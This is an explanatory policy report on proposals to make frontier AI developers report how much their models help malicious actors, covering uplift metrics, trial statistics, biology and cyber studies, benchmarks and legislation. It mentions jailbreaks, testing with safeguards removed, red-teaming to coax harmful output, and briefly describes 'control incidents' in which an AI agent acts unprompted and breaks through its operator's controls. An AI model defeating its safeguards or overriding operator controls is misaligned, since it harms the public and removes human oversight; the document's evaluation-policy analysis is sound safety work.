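# Proposals to make AI developers report how much their models help malicious actors

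## What uplift means and what a duty to report it would add

In AI policy, uplift is the increase in a person's or group's ability to carry out a task that comes from access to an AI model. People use the word mostly for harmful tasks, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that train the most capable models, which statutes call frontier developers, test for this kind of help and publish some of the results, mostly by choice. Legislators have begun to make this a duty. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety planning and incident reporting for these companies, and several bills before Congress would go further. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the think tank AEI, examines the state laws.

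How much a government would learn from a duty to report uplift depends on what developers have to measure, and the word "uplift" could cover many different measurements.

### Uplift, capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do, while uplift is how much the model adds to what a person can do. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes how developers test models for capabilities that could endanger the public, such as making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to develop. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They want testers to focus less on whether a model ever produces dangerous text and more on whether people can do more harm with it.

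A model can be highly capable and still provide little uplift. For example, a chatbot may explain perfectly how to repair a flat bicycle tyre, but thousands of free videos explain it too. If 90 in 100 beginners manage the repair with a video and 92 manage it with the chatbot, the chatbot has added very little. A better chatbot would also add very little, because few beginners are left to help. Researchers can meet the same limit in a real laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers who had no AI system mostly completed the protocol anyway.

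Risk depends on more than uplift. Someone has to want to cause harm, get past the safeguards (the refusals, filters and account bans that stop users from getting harmful help), and complete every other step of the plan. Suppose a harm takes five independent steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The whole plan then works about 3% of the time. A model that makes one step certain doubles that to about 6%. But if one of the steps is getting materials and the attacker cannot get them, help with the other four makes no difference.

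Anyone who turns uplift into a risk estimate therefore has to guess at other things too, and the guesses differ widely. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts and language models playing experts both estimated how much AI increases the total risk from ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The humans' estimates were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. This seems a good reason to ask developers to report uplift and leave the risk estimate to someone else. A developer can study how its model helps people, but it knows much less than an intelligence agency about how many of them are planning an attack.

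### What an uplift figure depends on

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. A value of 1 means the model added nothing, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. They treat that case as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

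The ratio is of little use without the two scores it is calculated from. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give U = 5, but a government is unlikely to treat them alike. A score of zero can also mislead, because in a group of only eight or ten people, as in some published trials, it may be bad luck.

Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A novice, a trained scientist and a state weapons team start with very different abilities, so a model that greatly helps one may do nothing for another. Developers specify the actor in their own rules. One company's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), set the threshold for CBRN weapons at "material uplift" that would let a "non-subject matter expert" reliably produce and deploy one. For cyberattacks, the actor is "moderately skilled", with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the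 field. A model could stay below both thresholds and still be very useful to a professional.

The task is harder to choose, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. They use safer stand-ins, and success at a stand-in does not always predict success at the real thing. Even for ordinary office work, the measured uplift depends on the task. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, separates uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the overall gain in the value of their work. People take on more of the tasks the model does well, so a study of their new tasks tends to find a larger time saving. Attackers can likewise choose the plan with which the model helps most, whereas a trial fixes the plan in advance.

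Then there is the baseline: the tools and information that the tester assumes a person has without the model. Total uplift is uplift against a baseline with no AI model in it, for example internet search alone. Marginal uplift is uplift against everything already available, other AI models included. Suppose that 10 novices in 100 complete some task with internet search, 30 with the best model already on the market, and 33 with a new model. The new model's total uplift is 3.3 and its marginal uplift is 1.1. Both figures are correct, and a company that may choose between them can make the same model look alarming or dull. (Vaccaro and colleagues use the word "marginal" for an advantage over documents, search engines and ordinary software, which is total uplift in the sense just given.)

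The same problem appears in legislation. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defined catastrophic risk in its July text as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incidents it lists include a model providing, for a CBRN or cyber weapon, "assistance that is not publicly available". It is unclear whether assistance counts as publicly available if a rival's chatbot already gives it to anyone who asks. If it does, the test is close to marginal uplift; otherwise it is closer to total uplift, and many more models would meet it.

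Testers can also run the model with its safeguards on or off. The figure measures how much help an ordinary customer could get when they are on, and when they are off, how much someone could get by finding a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards), stealing the model, or downloading one released for anyone to run and modify. A low figure with safeguards on may come from a harmless model or from a dangerous one behind good filters, so a regulator would want to know which. Extra tools, more computing time, further training on the subject and practice can also raise the figure, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to specify these conditions in advance.

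Organisations define uplift differently, as a comparison in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute focused on bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic focuses on CBRN weapons without defining a method. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has applied it to the difference between successive model versions, a comparison that involves no human. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that published results range from no significant effect to a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy, according to a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

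*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template for claims about uplift. Researchers have to fill in the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its margin of error, the alternative people had, and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template is probably overstated.

### Model cards and safety frameworks

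A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe it and its test results. Most public evidence on uplift appears in these cards, though it is often thin. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that cards reduce red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, to terse summaries that outsiders cannot reproduce. The summaries rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with web search, so a reader may learn that the model answered dangerous questions without learning whether the answers would have helped anyone.

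A safety framework is a developer's standing document that lists which capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds one. It applies to successive models, whereas a card describes a single model. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to some action, such as stronger safeguards. The "material uplift" lines quoted above are thresholds of this kind. Other companies word theirs differently. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic's is whether a model would "significantly help" people to deploy CBRN weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the companies test these commitments with different tasks and different scoring, so nobody can compare the results.

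### The parts of a reporting duty

A law requiring developers to report uplift has to specify which developers it covers, what triggers a report, what the report must contain, who receives it and who checks it.

Whether a developer is covered usually depends on its size. New York's RAISE Act has two tiers, with the heaviest obligations on "large frontier developers", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Lawmakers can also let an agency decide who is covered. A House bill would give that decision to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

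The trigger for a report may be a public event, such as a model's release, or something the developer discovers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a review whenever the uplift ratio passes a preset value or a model shows a qualitatively new ability. A trigger that depends on discovery works only alongside a duty to test, because a company that runs no trials discovers nothing.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that developers report the scores of people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, along with the ratio and its confidence interval. The model-only score shows whether the volunteers contributed anything or just passed on what the model wrote. A statute that required developers to report "uplift" without defining it would let each company choose its own actor, task and baseline.

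A report could go to the public, a regulator or a security agency. The choice affects its content, since a detailed account of where a model helps most would also interest attackers. The current federal proposals differ most in how they handle checking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

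Actual and proposed duties take three forms:

- notice to the government when a developer finds a dangerous capability, as in the House's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which despite its name covers some capabilities that provide "uplift" towards weapons;
- publication when a developer releases a model, as under California's SB 53;
- filing with a regulator, as under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

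One statute can impose several reporting duties. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report safety incidents.

### What companies must disclose today

Very little of this is yet compulsory in the United States. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad legal requirement for developers to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities that have not already caused concrete harm. General business law covers some related matters. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its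 product. California's law comes closest to covering uplift. It requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish both their methods for assessing certain risks, including those from bioweapons, and the resulting assessments, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Since then, the federal government has moved quickly, but almost entirely through voluntary measures. An executive order in June had already asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but kept it private (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models it covers (2026, *The Many Open Questions*). That month the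 administration's AI task force warned companies against delayed notification of incidents and began to plan a reporting system, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

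Most of the new reporting systems are also for incidents, and an uplift finding is usually not an incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes federal guidance from October on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks through its operator's controls. A model that helps someone plan an attack on request is following instructions, so it doesn't fit that definition. The task force's planned system is broader and would cover hacks and jailbreaks, but those are incidents too. Suppose a developer runs a trial before release and finds that novices do five times as well at a weapons-related task with its new model. No incident has occurred, but a duty to report uplift would require the developer to tell a government about the result while there was still time to ask for better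 safeguards.

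## Measuring uplift with human trials

A human uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without a model, then compares how well the two groups do. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the model. If people could choose, the most determined might all pick the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether the model or their determination had made them do better.

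### How a trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial is a good example because the team took care over every step.

The recruits stand in for attackers, so researchers must first decide what kind of attacker to study. Hong and colleagues wanted novices. They advertised at universities around Boston, on social media and at community events, and accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of the 153 people who joined, 81% were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects. They earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the study.

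All participants took the same four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 of them to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with the internet alone, using numbers from a public source of randomness so that anyone could check the draw.

The control group's tools set the baseline. In this trial, that group had search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked this group's access to chatbots and to AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus every current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The trial therefore measured total uplift with at least some safeguards removed.

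Keeping AI out of a control group is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that AI-written text now turns up in ordinary search results, that participants may use a commercial chatbot after hours, and that people who know each other may swap tips. All of these give the control group some AI help, so the measured uplift is too small. In the Active Site trial, four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

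Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that they never added up to a real procedure. Staff gave participants a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant items, but no instructions. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks within 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

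Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so researchers can blind only the scorers. In this trial, two couriers collected samples marked only with codes and mixed those from different groups before anyone assessed them. Blinding is harder when participants produce a written plan. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that people with a model wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists, so an experienced grader could probably guess who had used one.

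Researchers should also choose their analysis before they learn who was in which group. Otherwise, with five tasks and several ways to measure progress, they could pick whichever comparison looked best. Whom they count can also change the result. Hong and colleagues counted everyone they had assigned, and treated the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. On that basis, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded at growing cells. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, was 0.059, just above the conventional 0.05 cutoff for significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.025.

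### Calculating uplift and its uncertainty

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. The two standard figures are their difference and their ratio, which is Vaccaro and colleagues' U applied to success rates:

Difference = p₁ − p₀

Ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose 8 of 80 people succeed without the model and 16 of 80 succeed with it. Then p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 20%, so the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2.0.

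With so few successes, luck could easily have moved either number. Researchers express this with a 95% interval, a range calculated so that if they repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. For a ratio, they work with its natural logarithm, which has a standard error of:

√(1/16 − 1/80 + 1/8 − 1/80) = √0.1625 ≈ 0.403

The natural logarithm of 2.0 is 0.693. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.097 and 1.483, which convert back to an interval of about 0.9 to 4.4 for the ratio. The model may have more than quadrupled people's chances or slightly reduced them. The corresponding interval for the difference is about −1 to 21 percentage points.

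A larger trial would narrow the range. Power is the chance that a trial finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

With true rates of 10% and 20%, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 people per group. With 80 per group, the power is about 43%, so the trial would miss a true doubling more than half the time.

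This is a problem for any law that sets a numerical trigger. Suppose a statute required a report when the measured uplift ratio reaches 2. The invented trial above would lead to a report. But in a trial of that size, a model that made no difference would reach 2 by luck about one time in ten, and a model that truly doubled people's success would fall short about half the time.

The statute could instead require the whole interval to lie above 2, which would nearly eliminate false alarms. But with 8 successes in the control group, the model group would need 33, a ratio above 4, before the developer had to report anything. Worse, a developer could avoid reporting by running a small trial, because fewer participants mean a wider interval.

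A third rule would require a report unless the whole interval lies below 2. A small trial tends to give a wide interval, which would make a report more likely, so developers would have a reason to pay for larger trials. That seems the better incentive, though the rule would produce many reports about harmless models. Legislators would have to specify which rule applies, the minimum group size, and whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio.

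*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the small pilot in which most volunteers succeeded without AI, argues by contrast that pursuing statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies", and that researchers should describe in detail how a model changes what people do. Part of its reasoning is that nobody was using such studies for yes-or-no decisions, which would no longer be true under a numerical trigger.

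### The first trials

The early trials assessed written work. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some using GPT-4 and the internet and others using the internet alone. With GPT-4, biologists scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) had participants draft attack plans and also found no significant difference. Its participants used public models, which often refused to help, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less.

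Anthropic ran a trial in 2025 in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, people with the model did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, listed no such trial for the other six.

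### Novices in the laboratory

In the Active Site trial, four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in the model group, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Results like this are one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label, since the word implies an improvement.

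The trial was big enough to detect the effect its designers expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed, and a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than any of them expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a near-doubling.

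The choice between a difference and a ratio matters a good deal here. People with models did slightly worse, but the ratio could be as high as 2.6, so the third rule above would have required the developers of these models to report. The interval for the difference is only about −9 to +6 percentage points. Under a law that required a report only if the model helped an extra 10 people in 100 to succeed, the developers fairly clearly would not have had to report.

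Other measures showed some benefit. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks, and people with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group had got that far. A statistical analysis pooling all five tasks estimated a success ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right for novices using mid-2025 models.

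Even a large effect in a trial would not imply an equally large increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The UK's AI Security Institute has reported greater uplift. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute tested feasibility in a real laboratory. It also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including the institute's,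 as either very small or short.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models answered about 17% correctly, and those with the internet alone about 5%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices averaged 0.277 with models and 0.051 without, while experts using the internet scored 0.222. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

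The main result, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 5% success rate has odds of 5 to 95. The ratio of the two success rates is about 3.4. Both figures are correct, but an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the matching ratio of success rates, and the gap widens as success becomes more common. If success rose from 50% to 80%, the ratio of success rates would be 1.6 and the odds ratio would be 4. A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a model had passed a trigger because they used different formulas.

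The study also had few participants for the number of answers it collected. Ten of the 57 participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did all the work on six of the eight task sets. They alternated between working with models and without them, which removes differences in talent from the comparison, but ten people are too few to show much about how uplift varies from person to person. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, under one condition.

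One of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem, showed no benefit. People with models scored 0.534, compared with 0.582 for people without them. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the researchers suspect this gave the control group most of what a model would otherwise have found. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for the human participants, so the result is hard to interpret.

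### Trials with newer models

Developers have since tested more capable models, mostly in small trials that assessed written plans. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group, six people who had only the internet.

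Nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 errors as notable, and the group's average was well above that. The model averaged 4.0 errors in five runs where it worked alone as an agent with extra tools, so the biologists seem to have added little to what it could do without them. A regulator may therefore learn more about the model than about its users from a trial like this.

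Anthropic's exercises with Claude Mythos 5, published in June, produced stronger signs of uplift but had weaker controls. In one, six biologists were each paired with a specialist in using language models, and each pair designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Anthropic reports that two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with an expert in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But every team had the model, so the size of the uplift depends on the graders' estimate. In another exercise, five teams of non-experts planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

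Another developer, Reflection, tested marginal uplift by comparing its model with a rival's. In the trial, reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), 20 novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The groups' average scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but the median in both groups was zero, and the gap came almost entirely from one participant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The medians support that conclusion for the typical novice. But for a rare and catastrophic harm, the outlier may matter more than the median, and a trial of 20 people cannot establish how common such outliers are.

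METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows another way to compare models. In this pilot, researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make AI training code run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the other group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task did not involve misuse, but the design would suit misuse studies because no participant has to work without AI, and because measuring time is useful for tasks that most people would eventually complete.

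### Trials in cyber offence

Human trials of attacks on computer networks are rarer, though one from November 2026 found a large effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 participants, mainly by experience, and gave an AI coding agent to one randomly chosen person in each pair. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the target network.

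The people with AI averaged 65.95 points for the weaknesses they found, against 26.75 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. More importantly, 13 of the 20 people with AI got into the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of the 20 without. The difference is 50 percentage points and the ratio is 4.3. The method from the invented example gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 13 for the ratio, ignoring the pairing. By the sample-size formula, detecting a gap this large takes only about a dozen people per group. A small trial can therefore reveal very large uplift, but it is poorly suited to measuring modest uplift.

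The best individual score, 158, belonged to someone working without AI. The agent working alone scored 76, above the average of either group, but never reached the internal network. In this case, people working with the model reached that network, which few people did without it and the agent did not do alone. This result is very different from that of Anthropic's virology trial.

The trial's baseline of people working without AI is already somewhat artificial. In a survey for the same study, Yu and colleagues found that 95% of 167 people with experience of penetration testing had used AI tools for it in the past year. Comparing against people without AI shows how much AI has changed this kind of work, but not how much one more model would add. No published trial seems to have measured that for cyberattacks.

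### Why the results differ

Models have generally helped more with work on paper or on a screen than at a laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, draws this conclusion by comparing the two large studies of novices. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and watching. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

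But the models were also giving bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what happened in one of the tasks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group chose correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. This made it look as though most people had failed at the lab work.

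But many of the 56 had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%. Some of the others would no doubt have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues make a good case that some of the failure blamed on tacit knowledge was caused by the models, and better models can correct that.

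Participants' skill with AI also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices scored 0.253. People sometimes failed to ask for the right thing or did not trust a correct answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. Heavier users did no better than light users on the one task where the researchers could check, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise avoided the problem by giving every biologist a partner who knew how to use the model.

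*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do, but they are hard to design. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks received an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers. The researchers thought this would discourage cheating, since nobody gained by secretly using a chatbot, but it also gave people less reason to persist with a hard problem. A real attacker would presumably be more motivated, with or without AI, so it is unclear whether this biases the measured uplift up or down.

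A trial's length can raise or lower the uplift it measures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models kept improving on most task sets over time, while the scores of people without them hardly changed. A shorter study would have found less uplift. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, people with models learned to grow cells about six days sooner than the control group, some of whom caught up later. If that trial had ended after four weeks, the gap on that task might well have been larger. A regulator comparing two trials would need to know how long each lasted and, preferably, the scores at several points during each.

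### Why a trial may be out of date on publication

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. According to an essay by a METR researcher (METR, 2026), four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants could use some of them, but GPT-5 arrived six weeks into the eight-week trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The published result therefore averages over several models, most of them already superseded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect future trials to show greater uplift. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

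Human trials are hard to speed up. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, while the Active Site trial took eight weeks of laboratory work and more than a year of four people's time. The trial's $1.9 million cost is less of an obstacle for a frontier developer. METR points out that most of this cost is fixed, so testing another model on the same participants' tasks would be fairly cheap, and that skilled staff are scarcer than money. Trials with expert teams would be even slower, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to score.

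METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, covering several models at once, with quick automated tests for each release in between. The trials would show whether the quick tests still predict what people can do with the models. Under this schedule, a model may be on the market for some months before anyone measures its uplift properly. That may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

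## Tests that stand in for human trials

Because human trials are slow, developers mostly rely on proxy tests, in which they test the model by itself and infer uplift from its score. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier. Inferring uplift this way requires three assumptions that the score does not support: that would-be attackers lack the tested skill, that they could get it from the model, and that lacking it is part of what stops them.

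A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a model fails basic questions about laboratory work even when testers do their best to help it, it is unlikely to turn a novice into a virologist. A high score only leaves the possibility open. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

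### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical virology lab work, including troubleshooting experiments. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, answered 43.8% correctly.

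Newer models have scored even higher. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. In September, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Novices may get less out of a model than it can do alone, as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. A model that outscores experts on a written test therefore may not give a novice the equivalent of an expert troubleshooter, although people usually infer that it does. The comparison with experts can also mislead, because someone who gets 22% on a set of very hard written questions may run an excellent laboratory. A model with twice that score isn't necessarily twice as useful.

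A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. The virology test can no longer show models improving relative to human experts, because a model has already outscored every expert in the comparison, even though Mythos 5.1 still misses about four questions in ten. The test also barely separates some recent models. When Anthropic updated its version, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

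Progress on the test seems to have slowed too. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled. Mythos 5.1's score on the full test is only about a third higher than o3's. Models may be improving more slowly at this kind of work, or some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have wrong official answers, but nobody can tell which from the score.

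Anthropic still counts any score at or above the expert average of 0.221 as notable. Since o3 had already scored almost double that in 2025, meeting the threshold now provides very little information about a new frontier model.

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". Models also do well on harder tests. SecureBio's World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and outperformed all the experts except one, who had answered just two questions.

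### Agents attempting long tasks alone

Answering questions is a small part of any project, so developers also have models work through long tasks as agents, using tools such as web search and code. Anthropic has two such tasks in virology, which cover the planning needed to acquire a dangerous virus. Scores range from 0 to 1, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

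These tests require fewer assumptions about the user. If an agent can produce the whole plan, a person who can operate the agent can get the plan without having the skill to write it. The tests don't show whether that person could carry it out in a laboratory.

Long tasks are also harder to grade than questions with fixed answers. Anthropic also tests whether a model can get dangerous orders past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. It plans to drop the test because it now doubts that the results are "meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would function.

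### Expert red teaming

In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model on a harmful scenario and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's reviewers use a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model provides nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it provides rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. They also rate the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3.

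The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 for uplift. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The chemists' median was therefore 3 and their mean 2, so with a panel this small, the headline score depends on which average the developer reports. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

These ratings come closer to measuring uplift than a test score does, because the expert is judging help to a person. But the expert has to imagine what they would have done without the model. Experts are also a poor substitute for novices, and their ratings could be too low or too high. They have less to learn from the model, which lowers the rating. But Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward, so a novice might get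 a plan that looks just as good but doesn't work.

SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 also suggest that uplift depends on the user. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions, which tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical detail. SecureBio concluded that the lack of detail probably limits uplift for novices, but that the discussion of concepts may still help experienced people, who need direction more than instructions.

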